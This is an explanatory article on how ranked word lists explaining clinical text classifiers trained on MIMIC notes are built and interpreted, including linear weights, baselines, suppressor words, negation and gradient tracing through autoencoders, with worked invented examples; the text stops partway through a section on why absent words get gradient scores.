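# Explaining clinical text classifiers with ranked word lists: how the lists are made, read and checked

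## Clinical note classifiers and what a ranked word list is

A clinical note classifier is a program that takes the text doctors and nurses have written about a patient and returns the probability of a label, such as death in hospital or a particular billing code for the stay. Researchers train it on notes from thousands of past patients whose outcomes they already know. A ranked word list is a common way to explain its output. A method gives each word in the note an attribution score for how much it mattered to the prediction, and the list sorts the words by that score. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021), a survey of these methods, formally defines the goal as finding the contribution R_i of each input x_i, from x₁ to x_N, to the model's output S_c for class c. The methods calculate R_i differently, so two of them can rank the words of the same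 note differently for the same model.

### The MIMIC collections

Hospital notes are private, and most research on them relies on a few collections that outsiders may use. The main one is MIMIC-III, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) presented in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adults who stayed in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Of their 49,785 hospital admissions, 11.5% ended in death. The collection includes about 2 million free-text notes, by the count in *Three-level Hierarchical Transformer Networks for Long-sequence and Multiple Clinical Documents Classification* (2021). Access is free, but researchers must first complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement.

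Its successor, from the same hospital, is described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), and adds emergency department patients and covers 2008 to 2019. The release *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) runs to 2022 and includes 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations. The notes are a separate download, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. It has no nursing or daily progress notes, so anyone who wants to predict death from what staff wrote during the stay has good reason to keep using the older collection.

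MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap in the years 2008 to 2012, and their patient identifiers do not match, so a model trained on all of MIMIC-III may be tested on some of the same patients in MIMIC-IV. For this reason, the MIMIC team publishes a subset of MIMIC-III without the shared patients. In MIMIC-IV, three underscores replace each name or other identifying detail that software removed. Unless the researcher filters them out, these underscores are treated as a word and can appear in a ranked list.

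### What the notes look like

Clinical notes vary widely in length. In the collection that *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026) tabulated, an electrocardiogram report averaged 30 tokens (words or similar small units of text), a nursing note 264, a physician's note 752 and a discharge summary 1,623. Each patient has many notes, so their combined text can be much longer. In *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*, Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018) joined all of each patient's notes in MIMIC-III except the discharge reports. The combined texts averaged 13,064 tokens, and the longest had 789,906.

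Much of the text in clinical notes is copied or comes from templates. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from the Penn Medicine health system. They counted a word as duplicate if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and 50.1% of all words were duplicates. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, used more detailed data from an intensive care unit where the record software logs the origin of every character. In notes by residents, the doctors in training who write most of the text there, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates and 16% was typed or dictated. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 of these notes against orders, scans and test results and found at least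 one error in 86% of the notes. One note repeated a two-day-old statement that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the previous 24 hours.

If a resident writes a phrase once and copies it into each day's note for a week, a program that counts words will count it as seven observations, and by the end of the week the phrase may no longer describe the patient. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied text in emergency departments when software listens to the consultation and drafts the note, but the study did not check whether the drafts were accurate. Newer notes may therefore contain different words from the older notes a classifier learned from.

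Clinical notes also contain misspellings. *Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of English and Dutch Clinical Free-Text* (Fivez, Šuster and Daelemans, 2017) cites error rates from 0.1% to 10% for English clinical text, depending on the collection, and reports "sympots" and "phebilitis" in MIMIC-III. Some errors have no single correction. For example, "enemia" means anemia in a sentence about iron deficiency and enema in one about injected fluid. *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text* (Workman, Shao and colleagues, 2019) reports eight variants of "presents" in emergency notes from US veterans' hospitals. Abbreviations vary too. In a study of German discharge summaries, *Diagnosis decoded* (2025), Frings, Rust and colleagues had to merge "Z.n." with "Zn", two ways of writing "status post", which marks a past illness or operation.

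### What the classifiers predict

Clinical note classifiers are often trained to predict mortality, readmission, length of stay or diagnosis category. Mortality means death during the stay or within a fixed period after it, often 30 days or a year. Readmission means a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) still used readmission as a test, along with mortality and length of stay. Length of stay can be predicted as a number of days or as a choice among ranges. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, makes it a four-way choice based on the admission note. A diagnosis category is the broad group to which the patient's main illness belongs.

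The fifth task is billing. Hospitals label each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and a classifier tries to assign them from the discharge summary. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) used 8,922 codes across 47,724 MIMIC-III summaries.

Coding differs from the other tasks in what a good list would look like. Trained staff choose the codes after reading the signed notes, so most codes should have a passage that justifies them, and one can check whether the top words fall inside it. A forecast of death has no such passage, except in a discharge summary, which researchers usually leave out because it states the outcome. To keep a forecast realistic, *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) cut discharge summaries back to the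 sections a doctor would have at admission, about 400 words per patient. The top words in such a forecast are at best signs of risk.

### From a note to numbers

A classifier computes with numbers, so the text needs converting first, and the conversion limits what any later list can show. Take an invented note:

> Pt intubated overnight, family at bedside. Pt remains on levophed, no fever.

"Pt" is "patient", and Levophed is a brand of norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure.

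The simplest conversion is the bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and discards the order. Here "pt" gets a 2, ten other words get a 1 each, and every other word in the vocabulary gets a 0. Sushil and colleagues had 71,001 vocabulary entries even after dropping words that occurred fewer than five times in the whole collection. A misspelled "levophd" would be a separate entry, unrelated to the correct one, or would be dropped as too rare. Discarding the order can also give notes with opposite meanings the same bag. If the second sentence were "Fever remains, pt on no levophed", the bag would be identical, though this patient has a fever and does not need the drug.

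TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) keeps the bag but changes the values, so that words found in nearly every note count for little. In its basic form the value of a word is

count in this note × log(number of notes ÷ number of notes containing the word).

Suppose the collection has 1,000 notes, of which 900 contain "pt", 300 "fever", 200 "family", 50 "intubated" and 20 "levophed". With natural logarithms, "pt" drops to 2 × log(1,000/900), or 0.21, despite occurring twice. "Fever" gets 1.20, "family" 1.61, "intubated" 3.00 and "levophed" 3.91. These values are only the model's input, though they are easy to mistake for a ranking of importance. "Levophed" would have the same value whether the task was to predict death or a skin disease, because no model has been used to calculate it.

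A learned patient representation is a short list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a neural network computes from the text. Our note might become (0.12, −0.87, 0.40, …). The network learns from large amounts of text to give similar numbers to notes with similar content. A second note might read "Patient ventilated since last night, relatives present. Still needs norepinephrine, afebrile." It shares no words with the first, so their bags of words don't overlap, but a good learned representation would give the two notes similar numbers. However, a number such as −0.87 doesn't stand for a particular word, so it can't be shown to a doctor in a word list. To get back to words, one has to trace each word's influence through the network.

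Older methods are still used alongside newer ones. *Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions* (2026) ran logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on TF-IDF values and also tested several neural networks. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used both TF-IDF and learned representations to find patients with similar notes. Its TF-IDF entries included pairs of adjacent words, so "no fever" would get its own entry, which partly fixes the problem described above. Other work skips the separate classifier. For example, *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on MIMIC-III notes to predict what the record would show later.

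### A list and three questions about it

Suppose a bag-of-words model gives the patient in the first note a high risk of dying in hospital, and an attribution method returns this (the numbers are invented, and a plus sign means that the word pushed the predicted risk up):

| Rank | Word | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | levophed | +0.31 |
| 2 | intubated | +0.24 |
| 3 | family | +0.12 |
| 4 | fever | +0.05 |
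| 5 | overnight | −0.02 |

A reader of a ranked word list may want to know which words the model used, whether using them makes medical sense, or whether the things they describe cause the outcome. Only the first question is about the model, but people switch between the three without noticing.

If the method works, the score of "family" means that this word raised the predicted risk. Whether it did doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, and an experimenter can look into it by deleting the word and rerunning the model.

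Judging whether the listed words make medical sense takes someone who knows medicine. An intensive-care doctor would accept "levophed" and "intubated" at once. "Fever" may accurately reflect a model that was never given "no" and "fever" together, even though it looks like a mistake because the note records no fever. "Family" is harder to judge. Relatives gather at the bedside of a patient who is doing badly, so the word could predict death well without describing the illness.

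Patients on Levophed die more often because doctors give it to people in shock, so stopping the drug based on this list could kill someone. The classifier learned which words accompany death in past records. Ranking those words adds no information about what would have happened under a different treatment, however good the attribution method.

### Faithful, plausible, per-patient, global

A ranked word list can help with two questions, which researchers call faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it makes sense to a human expert. Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. An exact account of a model's arithmetic in terms of thousands of unnamed numbers is faithful but would mean nothing to a doctor, while a fluent summary can be plausible even if it has no connection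 with the model's calculations.

Faithfulness and plausibility also need different evidence. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained simple linear models to imitate a neural network that assigns ICD codes. They assessed faithfulness by comparing the linear models' outputs with the network's on new notes, which required no human judge. Plausibility required a clinician's opinion, but they had no new ratings, so they trained a model on 99 old cases to predict the clinician's verdict. It was correct 67.2% of the time. Their faithfulness test doesn't establish that the linear models and the network rely on the same words, because two models can reach the same answer using different words, particularly in notes where the same few terms often appear together.

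Lists also differ in scope. The table above is a per-patient list (also called "local"), which explains one prediction. A global list summarises the model over many patients. "Dialysis" might rank high on the global list but be missing from our patient's because the note never mentions it, and a rare word that decided one case may not appear on the global list. Building a global list from per-patient ones also requires a rule for combining scores. If a neural model treats a word as a bad sign in half the patients and an equally strong good sign in the rest, a plain average gives the word a score of zero and it drops off the list.

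A developer whose model failed to predict a death can use the list to see which words lowered the predicted risk. Sushil and colleagues add that an unexpected word near the top is a reason to explore the data further. Sometimes the model has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a template phrase that one ward uses for its sickest patients. Jin and colleagues mention two other reasons for wanting these lists, which are checking for bias against ethnic or social groups and European data protection law, which gives people a right to an explanation without clearly defining what counts as one.

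The other main use of these lists is at the bedside. As Wood-Doughty and colleagues note, clinicians often disagree about treatment and settle the matter by giving each other reasons, so they expect reasons from a program too. A developer looking for errors often gets the most use from an odd-looking list, provided it is faithful, but a clinician is more likely to be satisfied by a plausible one. The risk is that a doctor will trust a warning because "levophed" heads the list when the high score really came from "family".

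## Ranking the words of a bag-of-words classifier

With a linear bag-of-words model, a reader can work out exactly how much of a high score came from "levophed" and how much from "family", because the score is a sum with one term per word. Logistic regression is the usual example. Training sets a weight for every word in the vocabulary, and the score of a note is

score = intercept + weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

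Each value is the word's count or TF-IDF value in the note, and the intercept is the score of an empty note. The model converts the score to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means 50%. To explain a prediction, one calculates for each word

contribution = weight × (value − baseline).

The baseline is the value the note is compared with. The simplest choice is zero, in which case the comparison measures what the word adds to an empty note.

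### Weights and contributions

Suppose a model that predicts death in hospital has an intercept of −2.0, and four words from its vocabulary occur in a patient's note (all numbers are invented):

| Word | Weight | Value in the note | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| expired | 3.0 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| intubated | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| family | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| ambulating | −1.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to +1.6, so the score is −0.4 and the probability of death is 0.40. Without "expired", which is hospital language for "died", the score would be −1.6 and the probability 0.17.

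Sorting the words by weight gives a global list, since the weights are the same for every patient. The order can be quite different when the words are sorted by contribution, which gives a separate list for each patient. "Ambulating" (walking) has the second-largest weight, ignoring sign, but in this note it moves the score no further than "family" does. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) calls the weight a feature's importance and the contribution its influence. The distinction is useful because "the most important words" in a paper could be ranked by either.

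Contributions are in log-odds, so they can't be read as percentage points. A contribution of +1.2 multiplies the odds of death by about 3.3. This raises the probability from 0.17 to 0.40 for this patient, but only from 0.95 to 0.985 for someone whose other words add up to a score of 3.0.

Subtracting a word's contribution is also slightly different from deleting the word and rerunning the model. Werwath (2018), in *Automatic Coding for Neonatal Jaundice From Free Text Data Using Ensemble Methods*, used a version of TF-IDF that divides each count by the length of the note, so deleting one word shortens the note and slightly raises the values of all the others.

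A global list also has a problem of scale, because a word with a large weight can make little difference if its value is nearly always close to zero. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with a model of American wages. Not belonging to a union had the largest weight, −0.117, while a year of experience had a weight of 0.035. But experience varies by decades, and the union variable is always 0 or 1. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its variable put age, experience and education at the top of the list. The same correction works for words, and it moves rare words down the list.

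### Choosing the baseline

Zero is a natural baseline for text because words missing from the note then contribute nothing. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that this could mislead, since absence can be informative. For example, if notes describe most surviving patients as walking around the ward, a note that never mentions walking suggests a higher risk of death.

The main alternative is the word's average value across the training notes, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers a reasonable baseline for linear models. Suppose the averages are as follows, and a second patient's note has the same values as the first except that "ambulating" is missing:

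| Word | Weight | Average value | Contribution, first patient | Contribution, second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expired | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| intubated | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| family | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| ambulating | −1.5 | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.45 |

For the second patient, "ambulating" contributes −1.5 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.45 and ranks second on the list, although the word does not appear in the note. For the first patient, the contribution is now positive even though the note mentions walking and the weight is negative, because the word's value is below average.

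Both tables are correct. They describe the same model and predictions, and for the first patient both sets of contributions lead to a score of −0.4. The first set is added to the score of an empty note (−2.0), and the second to the score of a note with average values (−1.79). A zero baseline is suited to highlighting words in the text, and an average baseline to explaining why a patient's risk differs from the usual one. A published list should state which baseline was used.

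Common software uses the average by default, so many people use it without having chosen it. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that if a model is linear and its features are independent, weight × (value − average) is a feature's Shapley value. Shapley values, which are also used with neural models, divide the credit for a prediction among its features. The software package SHAP applies this formula to a classifier of film reviews in its tutorial *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, where the absence of the word "bad" is among the main reasons for one prediction. Most absent words don't appear near the top, because they are rare and their averages are close to zero, so those that do are common words with large weights.

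### Words that occur together

The list described so far is an exact account of the classifier's arithmetic. Problems arise when people read a weight as evidence that the word is associated with the outcome.

Suppose a medication template always prints "norepinephrine (Levophed)", and staff never write either name on its own. The two words then have the same value in every note, and only the sum of their weights affects the score. If the weights should add up to 1.0, then 0.5 and 0.5 give the same predictions as 1.0 and 0, or 3.0 and −2.0. With weights of 3.0 and −2.0, one name for the drug would look dangerous and the other protective.

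Regularisation usually determines which pair of weights the model learns. It is a penalty on large weights that developers add during training to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. L2 regularisation (also called ridge) penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for the even split, 1.0 if one word takes all the weight and 13 for the third pair, so L2 favours the even split. L1 regularisation (lasso) penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.0 for both of the first two pairs and 5.0 for the third. It rules out the third pair but does not favour either of the other two. With real words, which rarely match perfectly, L1 tends to keep one word and set the other's weight to zero.

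The choice of penalty therefore changes the list. Under L2, both drug names have a weight of 0.5 and rank below any word with a weight of 0.7, even though the drug as a whole matters more. Under L1, one name is near the top and the other drops off the list because its weight is zero. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a variable with a weight of zero may still be related to the outcome, since it may only be redundant. It also warns that the choice of which variable to keep can change with the training sample.

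The wage data include a real example of this. Age and experience rise together, and with almost no regularisation the weight of age was negative, although older workers in the data earned more. When the guide retrained the model on different subsets, the two weights had opposite signs, but which one was negative varied. A stronger L2 penalty made both weights positive and more stable. Retraining on several subsets takes little computation and is a useful check for word lists too. Readers shouldn't give a medical interpretation to a word whose weight changes sign between runs.

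Synonyms that replace each other behave differently, because each note tends to contain only one of them. In *Creating an automated trigger for sepsis clinical decision support*, Horng, Sontag and colleagues (2017) trained a linear model to recognise infection from nurses' first notes in an emergency department. Their model that used the patient's main complaint had weights of 2.10 for "sore throat", 2.09 for its abbreviation "st", 2.05 for the misspelling "abcess" and 1.98 for "abscess". They deliberately left the spelling uncorrected to show that the model could learn the variants from enough data. It did, but variants of just two complaints took up four of the top six places on the list.

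### Suppressor words

A word can also earn a large weight without having any association with the outcome. Imagine a ward where staff paste a checklist into the notes, and the checklist always contains the word "intubated", whether or not the patient is. Let s be the number of times that staff wrote "intubated" because it was true, and d the number of times they pasted the checklist. Suppose that s predicts death, while d depends only on who was on duty and has nothing to do with either s or death. The counts of the two words are then

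"intubated": x₁ = s + d

"checklist": x₂ = d

and the model can recover what it needs by subtraction:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s.

The best weights for "intubated" and "checklist" are in the proportion +1 to −1. "Checklist" therefore gets as large a weight as "intubated", but a negative one, and a reader would take it for a sign of good health, although on its own the word is useless for predicting death. Its weight cancels the false mentions of "intubated" that come from pasted checklists. A patient with four pasted checklists and no breathing tube has an "intubated" count of 4, and the −4 from "checklist" brings the total back to zero.

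Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. The derivation comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where x₁ and x₂ are channels of a brain recording and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The suppressor's weight can also be the larger one in absolute value. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general solution. Under that solution, if each checklist contained "intubated" three times and "checklist" once, the weights of the two words would be in the proportion +1 to −3.

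A suppressor's weight can also have the same sign as the informative feature's weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

Their remedy is to calculate each input's covariance with the model's score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across patients. In the checklist example, "checklist" has zero covariance with the score s, because d and s are unrelated, while "intubated" keeps a positive value. The calculation takes a few lines of code and needs only the notes and the scores. Covariances show which words go with a high score, but the weights are still needed to know what the model computes. For example, a drug name that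 L1 regularisation had dropped would get a high covariance through its twin, although the model doesn't use it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) adds that L1 regularisation doesn't guarantee that the surviving words are free of suppressors. Deleting words doesn't expose suppressors either, because removing one makes the predictions worse. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model gives age a weight to correct the blood pressure reading.

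These demonstrations use simulated data, brain recordings and images, so they don't show how often suppressors reach the top of a list made from hospital notes. Suppressors probably do sometimes, because so much of a note comes from templates.

### Negated findings

A bag of words discards word order, so "no pneumonia" adds one to the count of "pneumonia", just as a diagnosis would. The weight of "pneumonia" therefore reflects both patients who had it and patients in whom a doctor ruled it out. "No" has its own weight, but that weight is the same whether the word comes before "pneumonia" or "pain".

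One fix is to add pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) to the vocabulary, so that "no pneumonia" gets its own weight. The single words usually stay in the vocabulary too, so the reader has to add their contributions to the bigram's to see the phrase's overall effect. Suppose "pneumonia" has a weight of +0.6 and "no pneumonia" has a weight of −0.9, and both have a value of 1. Together they lower the score by 0.3, but a list of only positive contributions would include "pneumonia" and omit "no pneumonia".

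Bigrams also miss negations that are not next to the word they negate, as in "no evidence of pneumonia". Longer sequences help but make the vocabulary much larger. *Identifying features of risk periods for suicide attempts*, a study of psychiatric records, used sequences of up to three words, so that "is not suicidal" could count as a unit.

The other fix is to mark negated words before counting. Horng and colleagues used a program based on NegEx, a set of rules for finding negations, to attach "_neg" to each negated term. "No fever, chills" became "fever_neg" and "chills_neg", whereas a bigram would have caught only the negation of "fever". In their published list, "swelling" has a weight of +0.20 and "swelling_neg" has a weight of −0.29, so a nurse's remark that there was no swelling counted against infection. Without the tag, "swelling" would have had the same weight whether or not it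 was negated.

Werwath instead deleted the three words after each negation. This stops "rule out jaundice" from counting as evidence of jaundice, but it also discards the kind of evidence that "swelling_neg" captured. It can also delete words that aren't negated, because Werwath had already removed the punctuation. In "No fever. Started phototherapy", the three words after "no" include "phototherapy", which is strong evidence of jaundice in a newborn.

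### Two published lists

Werwath's classifier uses the notes from a newborn's hospital stay to predict whether the stay should have a billing code for jaundice, a yellowing of the skin caused by the pigment bilirubin. The data were 7,092 stays from MIMIC-III, of which 2,868 had such a code. The word list comes from a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns its weights differently from logistic regression but adds them up in the same way. The words with the highest weights include "bili", short for bilirubin, and "phototherapy", the standard light treatment. Werwath inspected the list and concluded that the SVM relies on words relevant to jaundice.

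That seems fair for these words, and since the task is billing, it doesn't matter that the treatment comes after the diagnosis. The list is less informative about how the model tells cases apart. Werwath removed all numbers from the text, so "bili" can show that someone mentioned bilirubin but not whether the level was high. The list also comes from the weakest of the study's three models, an SVM that was right in 86.5% of cases. The other two, built from decision trees, reached about 91%, but there is no word list for them.

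The word list in the second example looks much stranger. *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trained a logistic regression to predict which of a patient's older notes an emergency clinician would open while writing a new one. The inputs were the words of both notes and facts about the old note, such as its age and type. Among the words of the old note, "md" had the largest positive weight, +0.44. A placeholder that replaces dates had a weight of +0.14, "cosigned" had +0.12 and "signed" had −0.16.

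None of these words describes an illness, but the task isn't to predict one. "Md" and "cosigned" suggest that a doctor wrote or approved the note, and "nursing" had a weight of −0.17, so the model may be using such words to recognise the kind of document. The list for one patient, who had come about a feeding tube, supports this reading. The model correctly suggested two older notes because of words such as "MD", "cosigned", "addendum" and "consult". The researchers opened the notes and found radiology consultations about the tube. A senior doctor had cosigned them with an addendum.

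It's harder to explain why "cosigned" should count in favour of a note and "signed" against it. The words may come from different templates, or one may be correcting for the other, as "checklist" did above. The weights can't show which explanation is right, and Jiang and colleagues call the single words difficult to interpret.

The words also improved the model's performance only slightly. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen opened note above an unopened one. The AUC was 0.962 with the age, type and similar facts alone, and 0.963 with tens of thousands of word features added. When they left out each patient's five most recent notes, which are easy to guess, the gain was larger, from 0.906 to 0.916. Anyone who publishes a word list from a model with other inputs should report this comparison, because a ranking of the words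 doesn't show how much they matter as a group.

### Chi-square lists and tree importances

Some lists of "top words" come from a chi-square test, which involves no classifier. For each word, the test compares the number of deaths among patients with and without the word in their notes to the numbers expected if the word and the outcome were unrelated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and "levophed" is in the notes of 20. The expected number of deaths among those 20 is 2. The statistic adds up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over four groups (died or survived, with or without the word). If 10 of the 20 die, it is about 36, and the word ranks high.

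The chi-square test scores each word separately, so two drug names that always occur together get the same score, and a pure suppressor, which helps prediction only alongside other words, gets a score near zero. This makes a chi-square list better evidence of association than a list of weights, but it describes the data, and a classifier trained on the same notes may give its top words no weight. The statistic also has no sign, so a word typical of survivors can rank next to one typical of deaths.

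Tree ensembles, such as random forests, have their own way of ranking words. A decision tree repeatedly splits the notes by whether a word's value is above some threshold, each time using the split that best separates the outcomes. This separation is usually measured with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of deaths in a group. A group in which half the patients die has an impurity of 0.5. If a word divides it into two halves with 80% and 20% deaths, each half has an impurity of 0.32, so the split lowers impurity by 0.18. The word's importance is the sum of such drops over all the trees, with each drop weighted by the number of notes at that split.

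Tree importances have no sign either, and they form only a global list. A word has no single weight to multiply by a patient's value, because its effect depends on the splits above it. "Fever" might raise the risk in notes without "no" and lower it in the rest. This flexibility can make trees more accurate, as in the jaundice study, but not always. Horng and colleagues found that a random forest beat the linear SVM on vital signs and demographic data, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.67. When they added the words of the nurses' notes, the two AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.86. They recommended the linear models, partly because the weights are easier to interpret.

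## Tracing a learned patient representation back to its input words

When a classifier takes a learned patient representation as input, its weights apply to the entries of a vector instead of to words. Each entry depends on thousands of words and each word affects many entries, so producing a word list requires tracing the prediction back through the vector to the input words.

In *Unsupervised patient representations from clinical notes with interpretable classification decisions* (2017), Sushil, Šuster and colleagues proposed using gradients to trace a learned patient representation back to its input words. Sushil and colleagues described the method more fully in their 2018 paper.

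### From 71,001 words to 800 numbers

The data were the MIMIC-III notes of 30,812 adults with a single hospital admission. The researchers used 24,650 patients for training, 3,081 for choosing settings and 3,081 for testing. They replaced numbers with a placeholder, removed punctuation and calculated a TF-IDF value for each of the 71,001 words in the vocabulary.

An autoencoder then compressed these values. This is a neural network that turns its input z into a shorter vector R and tries to rebuild z from R. Each entry of R is a weighted sum of all the word values, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

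R_h = σ(b_h + W_h1 × z₁ + W_h2 × z₂ + …)

Here h indexes the entries of R, b_h is a constant, W_hi is the weight connecting word i to entry h, and σ is the function logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. A second set of weights turns R back into 71,001 values. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the squared difference between the rebuilt values and the originals.

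The researchers used a stacked denoising autoencoder. "Denoising" means that the network is trained to restore inputs after a random share of them, here 5%, has been set to zero. It can do so only by learning which words go together. For example, it can restore a missing "levophed" from "intubated" and "vasopressin" (another drug that raises blood pressure). "Stacked" means that several such networks can compress the text one after another, but the researchers used a single layer with 800 entries, selected by a random search over settings.

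The autoencoder never used the outcomes, so a patient has the same vector R whatever the task. For each task, the researchers trained a separate neural network on R. The network that predicted death in hospital had seven layers of 160 units.

### The chain rule across two networks

Gradient sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when a word's input value changes slightly. A word can affect the output only through R, so its gradient combines two rates, one from each network. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the two rates for each entry of R and adds up the products:

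∂o_k/∂z_i = sum over all h of (∂o_k/∂R_h) × (∂R_h/∂z_i)

Here o_k is the output for class k. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) also describe the gradient as a sum over every path from the input to the output.

The formula that Sushil and colleagues printed in 2017 has no sum. It is

∂o_k/∂R_i × ∂R_i/∂z_i,

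which pairs word 1 with entry 1, word 2 with entry 2, and so on. The journal version has the same formula. The difference matters even in a tiny example with two words and two entries. Suppose the output's gradients with respect to the entries are 0.6 and −0.5. Word A changes the entries at rates of 0.4 and 0.1, and word B at rates of 0.2 and 0.3.

| Word | Through entry 1 | Through entry 2 | Full chain rule | Pairing by index |
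|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.15 |

Word B hardly affects the output because its two effects nearly cancel. Pairing by index does not account for the cancellation and gives B a score more than half the size of A's.

The printed formula is probably a slip in notation. Taken literally, it would give no score to any word numbered above 800, because R has no entry to pair with it. Anyone reimplementing the method can avoid this problem by joining the two networks and letting standard software calculate the gradient, which includes the sum automatically. One backward pass through the joined network gives the gradients of all 71,001 words for one class, whereas deleting words one at a time would take a separate run for each. It's easy to check the result by raising one word's value slightly,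 rerunning the model and comparing the change in the output with the gradient.

### Combining patients and classes

The rest of the method turns the gradients into one score per word. For N patients, numbered j, it is

S_ki = √[(1/N) × sum over all j of (∂o_k/∂z_i for patient j)²]

significance of word i = the largest S_ki over all classes k.

The first line is a root mean square, which produces a global list when computed over many patients. For a single patient, it reduces to the absolute value of the gradient and produces a list for that patient.

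Squaring the gradients before averaging them stops opposite effects from cancelling across patients. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in their paper on *NeuralSens*, a software package for this kind of analysis, trained a small network on simulated data in which the outcome was X₁² − 0.5 × X₂ plus noise, and a third input, X₃, had no effect. The gradient for X₁ is positive when X₁ is positive and negative when it is negative, so its average was about zero, the same as for X₃. The root mean square of the gradient was about 2 for X₁ and about 0.03 for X₃.

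But squaring also removes the direction of the effect. In the same example, the root mean square for X₂ is about 0.5, which doesn't show that X₂ lowers the outcome. A word list made this way has no signs, like one from a chi-square test. Pizarroso and colleagues report the signed average and the standard deviation alongside the root mean square, and a word list could do the same with two more columns. A per-patient list only needs to keep the sign of the gradient.

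Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, found that it matters for text that squared gradients don't show whether a word counts for or against a topic. They trained a neural network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and ranked the words of each post by squared gradient. In a post about space, "ride" counted against the topic they were explaining, but the squared gradient highlighted it just like words in favour. They also deleted words from correctly classified posts, starting with the highest ranked. Accuracy fell faster than when they deleted words at random, so the ranking did find words that mattered, but it fell faster still when they ranked words with a method that gives signed scores.

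Taking the maximum over classes causes a different problem. Suppose a model chooses among 20 diagnosis categories and predicts a digestive disease. "Bowel" has a gradient of 0.20 for the digestive category and smaller ones for the other categories. "Wheezing" has a gradient of 0.02 for the digestive category but 0.30 for the respiratory one. Taking the maximum ranks "wheezing" above "bowel" on a list meant to explain a digestive diagnosis. Using only the gradients for the predicted class avoids this. With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, such as death and survival, taking the maximum makes no difference, because whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount.

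A global list also depends on whether the gradients are calculated for a probability or for the score from which the model calculates it. For two classes, the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of its log-odds times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a predicted risk of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. If a word changes the log-odds of two patients with these risks at the same rate, then after squaring, the first patient counts more than 600 times as much as the second. A list based on probabilities therefore mainly reflects patients with predicted risks near 50%. Using the gradients of the score instead removes this effect.

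### Why absent words get scores

Words that the patient's notes never mention can rank high on a gradient list, and some did in the per-patient lists that Sushil and colleagues published. The encoder's formula shows why. For a single layer, the gradient of entry h with respect to word i is

∂R_h/∂z_i = R_h × (1 − R_h) × W_hi.

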